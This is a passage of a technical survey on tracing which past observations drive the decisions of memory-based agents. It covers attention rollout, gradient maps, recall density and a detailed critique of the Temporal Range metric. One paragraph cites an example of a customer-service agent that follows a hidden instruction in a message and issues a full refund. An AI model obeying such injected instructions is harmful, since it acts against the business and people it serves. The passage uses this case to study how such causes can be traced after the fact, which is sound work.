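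where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tilde{A}_1 = A_1$. Multiplying the tables adds up all the paths from an input to a later position. In the example, and assuming that position 40 looks only at itself in the first layer, the path from frame 6 through position 20 has a weight of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. Frame 20 gets 0.27 and the current frame gets 0.55.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared the results with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. They also tested a variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word. The rank correlations for the last layer were as follows:

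| | Blanking out words | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the first layer, before any mixing, the raw weights had a correlation of 0.69 with blanking out, but by the third layer the correlation had fallen to −0.11. Rollout clearly helps here, but on a larger model trained to classify sentence sentiment, none of the three methods had a correlation with gradients above 0.14 in the last layer.

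That isn't surprising given how much rollout leaves out. It doesn't use the value vectors, so it would still give frame 6 the larger share in the 0.7 and 0.3 example. It also leaves out the layers between the attention layers, and it assumes an even split between attention and the old vector. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information under rollout's approximation, not of how the network's internal vectors change.

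Rollout also doesn't depend on the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that an image classifier gets the same rollout map whichever class scores highest. A Battleship agent would likewise get one map for all five actions. If a policy and a value head share a transformer and read from the same position, they get the same map even if they use different parts of the past.

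Policies have an additional problem, because a mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. Every position can attend to the first frame, so that frame has more paths to the decision than any other. In a two-layer network with four frames, where every position spreads its weight equally over the frames available to it, rollout gives the first three frames 26%, 19% and 16%. The first frame is the brightest of the three even though the network has learned no preference for it. Abnar and Zuidema used networks without such a mask, and recommend correcting for this effect before using rollout on networks that have one.

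The distortion doesn't always favour early inputs. *AtMan* (2023) also tested rollout on masked models that generate text. The maps had large artefacts at the last two patches of the image, possibly because of the mask. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23 out of 100 at finding the relevant text, compared with 74 for the paper's own method, which alters attention and measures the effect on the output.

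Attention flow did slightly better against gradients, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of positions, so an episode twice as long takes 16 times as much. This rules it out for games that last thousands of steps.

### Gradients through the whole transformer

The gradient method from the recurrent case uses the same formula for a transformer, and Wang and colleagues include one among the seven memory models they study. The map accounts for everything that rollout ignores, including the value vectors and each image's effect on the attention weights, and it differs between actions. The backward pass goes through the layers instead of the time steps, so an image doesn't lose influence just because it is old.

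The code can still cut off the gradient by accident. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) made transformers work on a large set of 3D games by changing the order of operations in each layer and adding gates. Their network averaged 118 on a scale where a human scores 100, compared with 99 for an LSTM. To save computation, each of its 12 layers stores vectors from 512 past steps, and training treats these vectors as constants. Differentiating the network without changing this would give a gradient of exactly zero for every image that affects the decision only through the stored vectors.

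The remedy is to recompute the stored vectors from the saved images without blocking gradients. This doesn't change the network's outputs, because the block affects only the backward pass. But the recomputation must keep the same limits on how far back each layer can attend, or the Q values won't match those from the original game.

These stored vectors are another reason not to rely on attention weights. Position 40 in one layer can draw on a vector that itself drew on older vectors in the layer below, so information in Parisotto and colleagues' network can travel up to 12 × 512 = 6,144 steps. An image from 2,000 steps ago has no attention weight at the decision because no head can attend that far back directly. It can still influence the decision through the positions in between, and the gradient includes this influence. The gradient is correctly zero for steps too old for any path to reach.

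### Reading from an external memory

Some agents combine a recurrent network with a separate table that they write to and read from. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built an agent that writes one row at every step. To read, the agent compares a search key with all the rows and computes a weighted sum of them, much like an attention head. Each row corresponds to one step, so the read weights are easy to plot against time.

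In one of their tasks, the agent sees a coloured square on a wall for five seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and then must choose the matching square from four. On step 526, when the choice phase began, one set of read weights fell almost entirely on the first few steps, when the agent was facing the square. An LSTM without the table did only slightly better than chance.

Hung and colleagues also used the read weights for training. If a strong read on step $t'$ puts weight $w_{t'}[t]$ on an earlier step $t$, their algorithm adds an artificial reward to that step:

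$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + c\,w_{t'}[t]\,\hat{V}_{t'+1}$$

$\hat{V}_{t'+1}$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward just after the read, and $c$ is a constant. In a harder version of the task, the agent has to find the coloured square first. When the apples were worth a lot, agents without the artificial reward failed to learn this, but the agent with it learned to seek out the square. The read weights must therefore have fallen on useful moments often enough to learn from, which is better evidence than a plausible-looking plot. The algorithm ignores weak reads, which makes sense because read weights add up to 1 even when the agent has no use for its memory.

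But an agent can read memories that its actions don't depend on. In another task, the agent has to pick up a key at the start to open a door much later. Once it is in front of the door, the best action is to walk towards it whether or not it has the key, so the policy doesn't need to remember anything. The agent still reads its memories of the start because it needs them to predict whether it will get the reward. Someone looking at a plot of the read weights could easily think the memory of the key was guiding the agent's movements.

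Mixing is also a problem for external memories, because each row is computed from the current image, the recurrent network's output and whatever the agent read on the previous step. A high weight on row 300 may therefore reflect something from step 6 that the agent had just retrieved. The recurrent network also carries information forward without any reads. Gradients through the reads, the writes and the recurrent network would cover all these routes.

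### Attention-like maps for state-space models

State-space models have no attention weights, but it is possible to compute something similar. Mamba, a newer state-space model than the linear recurrent unit, makes its matrices depend on the input:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Writing the output in terms of the inputs gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t}\big(C_t A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}B_j\big)\,x_j$$

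The bracketed term measures how much of input $j$ ends up in output $t$, so it acts as an attention weight. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) introduced this view of Mamba and used it to build tools for explaining the model's outputs. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these can be negative and needn't add up to 1. Mamba also has about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer, so a readable map has to combine a great many of them.

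The weights treat $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as fixed, although they depend on the inputs. An image that causes the model to erase its state would have a large effect on the output, but its weight wouldn't reflect this. The original version also covers only the state-space part of each layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the surrounding gate and short convolution, and extends the approach to other recurrent models such as Griffin and RWKV. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that there are still few thorough studies of how to explain Mamba models. For a policy with a Mamba memory, ordinary gradients seem safer because they include the effect of the inputs on the matrices.

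### Tracing the actions of trained agents

The clearest example in a transformer agent is *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023), which trained a three-layer decision transformer on 24,000 recorded games in a small grid world. A decision transformer predicts the next action from past observations, past actions and a target reward. The agent starts next to a ball or a key, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. This is a good test for a memory map because on the usual route only the first frame shows the starting object.

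In one head of the first layer, the positions for observations and actions put a lot of weight on the starting frame. To check whether the information came from there, Bloom used activation patching. He changed the object from a key to a ball, which shifted the difference between the logits for the two turns from about −0.1 to −8.3. He then copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured how much of the original difference this restored. The information about the object went directly from the starting frame to the frame on which the agent has to choose.

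The attention weights were harder to interpret when Bloom set the target reward to zero. Many positions then put their attention on the target-reward entry for one particular step. The target is the same number on every step of a game, so that entry can't have given the network any extra information about the target. It may serve the same purpose as BERT's separator marker. Bloom says he doesn't yet understand the network's circuits, so the patching result shows where the information travels but not how the network uses it to make a choice.

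In one of the four possible layouts, the agent sometimes turns around at the end of the corridor and looks at the object again. A map of its decision could then correctly highlight the second look and leave the starting frame dark, because the agent would have relied on seeing the object again instead of remembering it from the start.

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) looked for similar patterns in a large language model, Qwen3-32B. The model wrote a text, received a score, and tried again with all its earlier attempts and scores in its context. Of 2,048 attention heads, 597 (29%) put significantly more weight on either high-scoring or low-scoring attempts, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This correlation doesn't show that the heads affected the next attempt. If later attempts tended to score higher, for example, a head that puts more weight on recent text would show the same pattern.

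Several papers from 2026 study language-model agents that use tools. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's record into pieces, such as user messages, reasoning steps, tool calls and observations, to identify which of them led to a given action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides a benchmark for this task, with labels for individual pieces. Earlier benchmarks mostly focused on finding the step that caused a failure, while this one covers agent behaviour more generally.

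Language-model agents reread the reasoning they write, so much of an old observation's influence passes through the agent's own text. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund the money, and then does so. A gradient map for the refund would hold the recorded text fixed, so it might highlight the agent's decision and show little at the message that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* instead changes a step and checks whether the outcome changes. It argues that asking a language model to read the record and pick the responsible step works badly, citing a best accuracy of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark. That benchmark is from 2025, so current models may do better.

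*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) defines the source of an action as the earliest step that commits the agent to the aspect of the action being asked about. Its benchmark gives exactly one correct source for each question, along with the chain of steps linking that source to the action. Having a single source makes answers easy to score, but it doesn't allow for actions that two observations jointly caused.

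Many of these agents also have an external memory and retrieve text from it that seems relevant to the current observation. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of such memories, distinguishes the full store from the part the agent retrieves for a particular action. A gradient map can only cover the retrieved part. If the agent acted badly because the search missed an important note, the note was never a model input, so it has no gradient. To find it, one would have to add it to the context by hand and run the step again.

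## Summarising many maps in one profile or number

A Battleship game of 40 steps has 40 decisions, each with its own map of every frame so far. That makes 820 frames to look at, which is more than anyone will check. A researcher who needs a figure will probably pick a striking map, but it may be the only one of the 40 that highlights an old frame. In the main text of the 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper, each example map covers the ten frames leading up to one decision. Maps like these can show that an agent sometimes depends on old frames, but not how often.

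Wang and colleagues therefore also average over many episodes to get a profile called the recall density. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reduce the gradients to a single number, Temporal Range. The recall density is easy to interpret once the reader knows what it misses. Temporal Range has a more serious problem, because its published formula doesn't measure the look-back it is supposed to.

### Recall density

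To compute the recall density, record a number of episodes and do the following for each:

1. Take the last decision before the episode ends, on step $n$, and compute the gradients of its Q values with respect to every image, as for an ordinary map.
2. Add up the absolute values over all pixels, colour channels and actions (the L1 norm). This gives one number per image, $z(t)=\sum_a\|\nabla_{o_t}Q(\hat{s}_n,a)\|_1$.
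3. Divide each number by the episode's total, so that the shares $\delta(t)=z(t)/\sum_i z(i)$ add up to 1.
4. Replace the step number $t$ by the normalised time $\tau=t/n$, which runs from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the decision.

Then average the shares over all the episodes. For an agent that outputs action probabilities, use those in place of the Q values.

The one-number memory from earlier shows what such a profile looks like. Its gradient is 1.1 for the current observation and $0.1\times0.9^k$ for the one $k$ steps back. In an episode of 30 steps, these add up as follows:

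| | Sum of gradients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First ten observations | 0.08 | 4% |
| Middle ten | 0.23 | 12% |
| Last ten, including the current one | 1.65 | 84% |

For comparison, an agent that depended equally on everything it had seen would have 33% in each third.

Dividing by the total makes every episode count equally. Without this step, a few episodes with very steep Q values could determine the whole average. But an episode in which the Q values barely depend on any image then counts as much as the others, so the undivided totals are worth reporting too.

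### What the profile hides

The 84% in the last third combines 56% from the current observation and 28% from the nine observations before it, so it doesn't show that this memory mostly ignores the past. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that if an agent on a fully observable task had learned to ignore old observations, all of its recall density would be in the last third. But an agent can also have all of its recall density there and still depend heavily on the past. Giving the current observation its own bar in the plot would distinguish the two cases.

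Normalised time also makes the profile depend on episode length. If the same memory runs for 300 steps instead of 30, the last third covers 100 observations and its share rises from 84% to more than 99.99%. In CartPole, an episode ends when the pole falls, so a policy that balances the pole for longer can appear to rely less on old observations just because its episodes are longer.

Normalised time is the right choice when information has a fixed place in the episode, while lag suits a memory that fades at a fixed rate. In the task by Hung and colleagues where the agent sees a coloured square at the start and has to pick the matching one at the end, the square always appears near $\tau=0$, however long the episode lasts. Sorting by lag would spread it over many positions.

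Averaging is also a problem when episodes differ in length. Suppose an agent depends equally on every observation in two episodes, one with 10 observations and one with 100. Each observation has a 10% share in the short episode and a 1% share in the long one. Averaging the shares at the same normalised time gives 5.5%, almost all of it from the short episode. Adding up the shares within each third of an episode before averaging avoids this, because each third then has about a third of the total in both episodes. Wang and colleagues plot their densities in bins (three in one figure and sixteen in others), but anyone writing new code should check that it adds the shares within each bin.

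The L1 norm can also give a lot of weight to the background. A small Battleship image has 49,152 numbers. Suppose a marker covers 432 of them with a gradient of 1 each, and the rest have a gradient of 0.01. The marker then contributes 432 and the background 487, so more than half of the frame's total comes from pixels that would look black on the map. Those pixels may really influence the agent, but we can't tell from the profile alone whether the agent depends on the marker or weakly on the whole image, so we still need to look at a few maps.

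The recall density's biggest limitation is that it covers only the last decision of each episode. This is ideal for the coloured-square task, where the decision that needs memory comes at the end. In CartPole, a weak policy's last decision always comes just before the pole falls, in a situation the policy may rarely meet otherwise. In Battleship, the interesting decisions probably come mid-game, when there are old misses to avoid and ships left to find. A simple remedy is to pick one or more random decisions from each episode and treat each as the end.

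Even then, the average can hide different behaviours. If the profile has 50% in the first third and 50% in the last, the agent may depend equally on both at every decision, or it may depend only on the start in half of the episodes and only on recent frames in the other half. Plotting the individual episodes as thin lines behind the average would show which. It would also show how much the average depends on chance, which is a concern with small samples such as the five episodes per memory model in the 2025 summary figure by Wang and colleagues.

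### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted a single number of steps, so that they could compare agents and tasks directly. They take a window of $T$ steps. The policy has an output $y_s$ at every step $s$, such as its action logits, and $J_{s,t}$ is the Jacobian of that output with respect to an earlier observation $x_t$. For each observation, they average the size of the Jacobian over all later outputs in the window. They then use these averages as weights:

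$$w_t=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\|J_{s,t}\|,\qquad \hat\rho_T=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The experiments use the Frobenius norm as the size. $T-t$ is the lag, and $\hat\rho_T$ is the Temporal Range, which is meant to be the average look-back in steps. If we picked a past observation at random, with probability proportional to its influence, $\hat\rho_T$ would be its expected age.

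Multiplying all outputs or all inputs by the same number doesn't change the Temporal Range, because the factor cancels. We can therefore compare two networks whose outputs are on different scales, which is risky with raw gradients. But the scaling has to be uniform. CartPole observations contain positions and speeds, and changing the units of only the speeds would change their share of each Jacobian, and possibly the Temporal Range. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list dependence on preprocessing and the choice of norm among the measure's limitations.

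Scaling is also a problem when some decisions are much more sensitive than others. If the policy outputs probabilities, the gradients are tiny when it strongly favours one action, as with the maps. The recall density divides by each episode's total, but Temporal Range adds the raw Jacobian sizes from all decisions in the window, so it mostly reflects the decisions where the policy was undecided.

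A more basic limitation is that an average does not measure spread. A policy that depends half on the current observation and half on the one from 20 steps ago has an average lag of 10, and so does a policy that depends only on the observation from 10 steps ago. A context of 11 observations would be enough for the second policy but would exclude half of what the first one uses. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues nevertheless describe the measure as an upper bound for choosing the context length.

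The one-number memory shows how far off this can be. Over a long episode, its average lag is 4.5 steps if we include the current observation. In one of their experiments, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set the window to the Temporal Range plus 1, rounded up, which would be 6 observations for a range of 4.5. Those 6 observations account for only 73% of the total gradient. It would be more cautious to choose a context long enough to cover, say, 95% of the gradient, and this length can be calculated from the same gradients.

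### The axioms

The formula comes from research on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as the links between them. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether these networks use information from distant nodes. Researchers had often inferred this from the size of the graphs or from scores, much as people infer that an agent uses its memory because the task seems to require it.

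Bamberger and colleagues started with a linear map that has one number per node, where $L_{uv}$ is the strength with which the input at node $v$ influences the output at node $u$. They wanted the range at node $u$ to have four properties:

- It depends only on influences that arrive at $u$ (locality).
- If the output at $u$ is just a copy of the input at $v$, the range is the distance between the two nodes.
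- If two maps have no pair of nodes in common, the range of their sum is the sum of their ranges.
- Making all influences $\alpha$ times as strong multiplies the range by $|\alpha|$.

Only one formula has all four:

$$\rho_u=\sum_v|L_{uv}|\,d(u,v)$$

The proof uses the fact that any linear map is a sum of single influences, each from one node to another. Locality removes the influences that don't arrive at $u$. The range of each remaining influence must be its strength times its distance, and the range of the whole map must be the sum of these ranges.

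With this formula, five separate influences from a distance of 1 give a range of 5, although none comes from further away. Bamberger and colleagues therefore also define a normalised version, which divides by the total influence to give an average distance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues adapt both versions to memory. They replace nodes with time steps and distance with lag, and allow each output to be a list of numbers. A policy isn't linear, so they apply the formula to its Jacobian.

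The axiom for the average version contains a slip in both papers. For two maps $L_1$ and $L_2$ that have no inputs in common, it requires the range of $\alpha L_1+\beta L_2$ to be the average of the two ranges, weighted by $|\alpha|$ and $|\beta|$. For an output that adds the observations from 1 and 3 steps ago, $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives an average of 2. But we could also write the observation from 1 step ago as one half of twice that observation. The weights are then 0.5 and 1, and the average is 2.33, so the axiom requires two different ranges for the same output, which no formula can give.

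Weighting each part by the total size of its influences fixes this. The published formula then follows from the axioms as before, so the error is in the wording and doesn't affect the result.

However, the axioms leave two choices open. One is which matrix norm to use, since the argument works for any of them. Suppose the current observation has a single gradient of 2 and the observation from 12 steps ago has four gradients of 1. Their Frobenius norms are both 2, but their absolute values add up to 2 and 4. The average lag is therefore 6 steps with the Frobenius norm and 8 with the sum of absolute values.

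The other choice is how to handle several outputs. The linear map in the argument by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues has one output, at the end of the window, whereas a policy acts at every step. Averaging the Jacobian sizes over all later outputs doesn't follow from the axioms, and it causes most of the problems described below.

### Results for four architectures

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used PPO to train LEM, GRU, LSTM and linear oscillatory state-space model (LinOSS) policies for 10 million steps each. In Stateless CartPole, the observation leaves out the positions, so the policy has to work them out from earlier observations. The noisy version adds random errors. RepeatFirst requires the policy to recall an early value later in the episode, and Copy-$k$ requires it to output the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago.

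The table below gives the Temporal Range in steps, with the score in brackets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (0.99) | 1.9 (1.00) | 9.6 (0.96) | 12.4 (0.91) |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 (0.89) | 4.4 (1.00) | 13.7 (0.93) | 12.5 (0.80) |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3 (0.53) | 9.8 (0.49) | 15.3 (0.41) | 14.2 (0.47) |
| RepeatFirst | 17.8 (0.54) | 3.7 (0.36) | 12.5 (1.00) | 21.2 (0.91) |
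| Copy-1 | 10.6 (0.98) | 8.4 (0.98) | 12.3 (0.44) | 11.1 (0.85) |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 (0.82) | 7.9 (0.95) | 17.3 (0.39) | 13.3 (0.46) |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 (0.46) | 10.5 (0.65) | 17.3 (0.33) | 14.7 (0.39) |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 (0.52) | 12.2 (0.47) | 15.9 (0.41) | 16.7 (0.51) |

According to the abstract, Temporal Range stays small in fully observed control and grows with $k$ in the copying tasks. On CartPole, however, only the GRU has a small value, and the LinOSS policy has practically the same value whether or not the positions are visible (12.4 and 12.5). The paper's text is also inconsistent about CartPole. One passage cites the table but gives about 1 for the GRU and about 3 for LEM, where the table has 1.9 and 9.9. A later passage gives about 2 and about 10. The lower numbers may be left over from an earlier set of runs.

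The values mostly increase with $k$, but the GRU's increase from 8.4 to 12.2 is less than half of the increase in $k$, and its score falls from 0.98 to 0.47. A policy that fails at Copy-10 isn't reliably using the observation from 10 steps ago, so we can't use its Temporal Range to judge whether the measure works. The LSTM scored below 0.5 on every copying task. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues restrict their claim to cases "where policies are competent", which covers fewer than half of the copying results.

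Copy-1 is the most informative case because three of the four policies did well at it. They only needed to look back one step, but their values are between 8.4 and 11.1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute overestimates by LEM and LinOSS to memory components that change slowly and so retain old observations. That is possible, but the formula would give a high value even without such components.

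### A perfect copier gets the wrong score

The following calculation isn't in the paper. A policy that outputs the previous observation at every step, and depends on nothing else, has a look-back of 1. In a window of four steps, observation 1 influences output 2, observation 2 influences output 3, and observation 3 influences output 4, each with a Jacobian of size 1.

| Observation | Later outputs | Weight $w_t$ | Lag $T-t$ | Weight × lag |
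|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Temporal Range is $3/(1/3+1/2+1)\approx1.64$ instead of 1 because the formula measures each observation's lag to the end of the window, not to the output that the observation influences. Observation 1, for example, influences only the output one step later, but its entry in the lag column is 3.

The discrepancy grows with the length of the window. For a policy that copies the observation from $k$ steps ago at every step, the same calculation gives

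$$\hat\rho_T=\frac{T-k}{H_{T-1}-H_{k-1}}$$

where $H_j=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1j$ is the $j$-th harmonic number and $H_0=0$. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list a Jacobian window of 32 steps among their settings. With $T=32$, a perfect copier gets the following values:

| | Perfect copier | LEM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Copy-3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| Copy-5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 |
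| Copy-10 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 |

Several of the reported values are close to the perfect copier's, including those for the GRU at Copy-1 and LEM at Copy-3, which both scored well. The formula therefore probably accounts for much of the apparent overestimate. The GRU at Copy-3 is an exception, as it scored 0.95 with a value well below 11.5.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prove that Temporal Range equals $k$ exactly for copying, but their proof assumes that the policy has a single output at the final step and that all earlier outputs are zero. The problem disappears in that case because the end of the window is also the output step. The agents in their experiments, however, act at every step.

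This also affects their calibration test, which measures how far the Temporal Range is from $k$ on average. A perfect copier would be off by 6.7 steps at $k=1$ and by 8.4 steps at $k=10$. The best result, 2.3 steps, is for the GRU at Copy-10, which scored only 0.47 on the task but did better on the calibration test than a perfect copier would.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tried using the largest Jacobian size for each observation instead of the average. For a perfect copier, every observation up to $T-k$ then has the same weight, and the result is $(T-1+k)/2$, or 16 for Copy-1 in a 32-step window. The reported values are 16.0, 16.0, 15.5 and 15.5 for Copy-1, and between 16.0 and 16.4 for CartPole. The formula gives 16, the average distance from the 31 past observations to the end of the window, for any policy that depends most on the previous observation and does so equally at every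 step. They instead attribute the clustering to the largest Jacobian size, which they say tends to be similar across tasks.

### A small influence can produce a large value

The sum in $w_t$ starts at $s=t+1$, so it excludes an observation's influence on the decision at the same step. Suppose a policy's output is 99.9% the current observation and 0.1% the previous one, so it has practically no memory. The sum omits the 99.9%, and the 0.1% cancels when we divide by the total, so the Temporal Range is 7.7, the same as for a perfect copier at $k=1$. If the 0.1% came from 20 steps ago instead, the value would be 25, higher than for a policy that only copies the observation from 10 steps ago.

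Without any influence from the past, all weights are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues exclude this case in their definition, although they later give it a value of 0. Even the smallest influence makes the value jump. If the strength of the influence depends only on the lag, the value in a 32-step window is at least 7.7. Copying from one step ago gives this minimum, and any influence from further back adds weight to observations further from the end. This contradicts their claim that a policy which uses only the last $m$ observations has a Temporal Range of at most $m-1$, which would be 1 for $m=2$.

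Three of the GRU's values are below 7.7: CartPole (1.9), RepeatFirst (3.7) and Stateless CartPole (4.4). Much larger gradients near the end of the window than earlier in it could explain this, but then the version with the largest Jacobian size should also be low, and it is 16.1 for the GRU on CartPole. The two sets of results may come from different training runs, or the code may compute something slightly different from the printed formula. It would be worth checking the code before relying on these numbers.

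The opening CartPole comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. A value of about 10 for LEM doesn't show that the policy looks back 10 steps on average, or that the past has much influence on it. The GRU may still depend less on older observations than LEM does, but the published values can't establish by how much.

### Measuring from the decision instead

It is easy to repair the formula. For each decision $s$, use the distance $s-t$ from the observation to that decision, and include the current observation with a lag of 0:

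$$\hat\rho_s=\frac{\sum_{t\le s}\|J_{s,t}\|\,(s-t)}{\sum_{t\le s}\|J_{s,t}\|}$$

The next step is to average $\hat\rho_s$ over the decisions. Bamberger and colleagues do the same for graphs. They measure the distance from each output node to the inputs that influence it, then average over the nodes. Their locality axiom requires this, since it makes the range at one node independent of what happens at the others. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues left that axiom out because it has no purpose when there is only one output.

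The difference is considerable:

| Policy | Published formula, 32 steps | Average lag from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% current observation, 0.1% previous | 7.7 | 0.001 |
| 99.9% current observation, 0.1% from 20 steps ago | 25.0 | 0.02 |
| Copies from 3 steps ago | 11.5 | 3 |
| One-number memory | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| Copies from 10 steps ago | 18.4 | 10 |

The values in the last column are for decisions with a long history. Early in an episode, a policy has little past to depend on, so its average lag is necessarily small. For the one-number memory, the average lag is 1.4 at step 10 and 3.8 at step 30, then approaches 4.5. To avoid mistaking a short episode for a short memory, one can leave out the first part of each episode or plot the average lag against the step number.

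Another drawback of including the current observation is that the average lag then depends on whether the network has a skip connection. Without one, the average lag of the one-number memory would be 9 instead of 4.5. To compare networks, it seems best to report the share of the total gradient that comes from the past, along with the average lag of that part alone. For the one-number memory with a skip connection, these are 45% and 10 steps. For the policy that takes 0.1% from 20 steps ago, they are 0.1% and 20 steps, which shows that the long look-back hardly matters.

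Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have posted only one version of their paper, from 5 December 2025, and it seems to have no public reviews. Recomputing their table with the repaired formula wouldn't require new training if the policies are still available, because the Jacobians are the same and only the averaging changes.

An older measure uses no gradients. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimate the mutual information between an agent's history and its current action, which is roughly how much knowing the history helps to predict the action. They need only observe the agent's behaviour, and their estimate gives a lower bound on the memory capacity of any agent that behaves the same way, whatever its internal design. But the estimate doesn't show how old the remembered information is. If a signal with two equally likely colours tells an agent whether to turn left or right,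 the agent needs one bit of memory whether it saw the signal 3 steps ago or 300.

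## Where gradients misstate what the memory does

A trained policy's gradients are only accurate for tiny changes to what the agent saw and can be badly wrong for larger ones. The recall density and Temporal Range use the same gradients, so they have the same errors.

### Decay and growth

If every step multiplies the influence of an old observation by 0.9, then after 50 steps 0.5% of it is left. With a factor of 1.1, the influence grows 117-fold, so a small change per step makes the gradient more than 20,000 times larger.

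A gradient of 0.5% may be correct but look almost black in a saliency map. Plotting the logarithm of each frame's total gradient makes such small values visible. If the plot is a straight line whatever the frames contain, it mostly shows how fast the memory fades. In that case, comparing frames of the same age with and without a marker is a better way to find out whether the marker matters.

The number of steps affects the gradient only because each step multiplies it by another factor. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, gave some units a slower time scale so that information could cross a long gap in fewer updates. With a factor of 0.9 per update, 1.5% of the gradient remains after 40 updates and 59% after 5. Two networks that remember the same observation can therefore have very different saliency maps because one carries it through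 fewer updates.

### Firmly held memories

Suppose a memory stores a cue $x$ as $\tanh(5x)$, a function that levels off at 1 and −1. With $x=1$ the stored value is 0.9999, and without the cue ($x=0$) it is 0. The cue is responsible for the whole value, but its gradient is only 0.0009 because the curve is almost flat there, a problem called saturation. A faint cue of $x=0.1$ has a gradient of 3.9, so a map would show it more than 4,000 times as bright as the strong one.

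Dividing each gradient by the total doesn't help. Let the output on step 40 be $\tanh(5x_6)+0.05\,x_{40}$, with both inputs equal to 1. Removing the old cue lowers the output by about 1, and removing the current observation lowers it by 0.05. Measured by gradients, the current observation has 98% of the influence and the average lag is 0.6 steps, even though nearly all of the output comes from the cue 34 steps earlier.

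Saturation may have affected one of the results of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. Their LSTM scored perfectly on RepeatFirst, which requires recalling an early value, but its Temporal Range was only 12.5. A policy that depended only on the first observation would have a Temporal Range of 31 if the 32-step window included that observation. A saturated memory of the first value would explain the low number, although the window may also have started later in the episode.

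Time makes saturation much worse. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a single neuron that feeds back into itself:

$$a_t = w\tanh(a_{t-1}) + h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the input. If $w$ is greater than 1, the neuron has two resting values, one positive and one negative, and returns to the nearer one after a small disturbance. It can therefore store one bit indefinitely, such as whether a shot was a hit or a miss. At a resting value $a^*$, each step multiplies the gradient by $w(1-\tanh^2 a^*)$, which is less than 1. Working this out for three values of $w$ gives:

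| $w$ | Steady input needed to flip the bit | Gradient factor per step | Gradient left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.000002% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.03 | less than one part in a trillion |

A memory that is harder to disturb appears darker on a gradient saliency map. Bengio and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a network stores information near a stable resting state in a way that resists noise, the derivative of its present state with respect to its past state goes to zero over time. They extend the result to memories that cycle through several states, but leave open whether it holds for chaotic ones. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) later addressed the chaotic case.

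*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) distinguishes memories by what information they lose. A memory with a single resting state eventually loses every difference between two pasts. One with two resting states loses small differences but retains which resting state it settled into. A gradient measures only the effect of small differences, so it vanishes in both cases.

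The earlier warning about gradients of exactly zero needs qualifying, because a memory that works very well can also produce them. With $w=2$, the gradient becomes too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers after about 60 steps, and the computer rounds it to zero.

A network trained by gradients can learn to use a memory whose gradient later vanishes, because the gradient only has to be large enough while the network is learning. Bengio and colleagues trained their neuron to store a bit from the first few inputs and ignore the noise that followed. Training succeeded in some runs with sequences of 20 steps, but success became very rare as the sequences grew longer. Firmly held memories may therefore be less common at very long lags, but an agent that has learned one will tend to have a dark map for it.

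A MinGRU whose gate stays nearly shut is a good memory without this problem, because it keeps both its old content and the gradient almost unchanged. With a gate of 0.01, 71% of both is left after 34 steps. Park and colleagues call a memory that can hold any value in a range a continuous attractor, and point out that small changes to the network's parameters usually destroy it. Raising the gate from 0.01 to 0.1, for example, leaves less than 3% after 34 steps.

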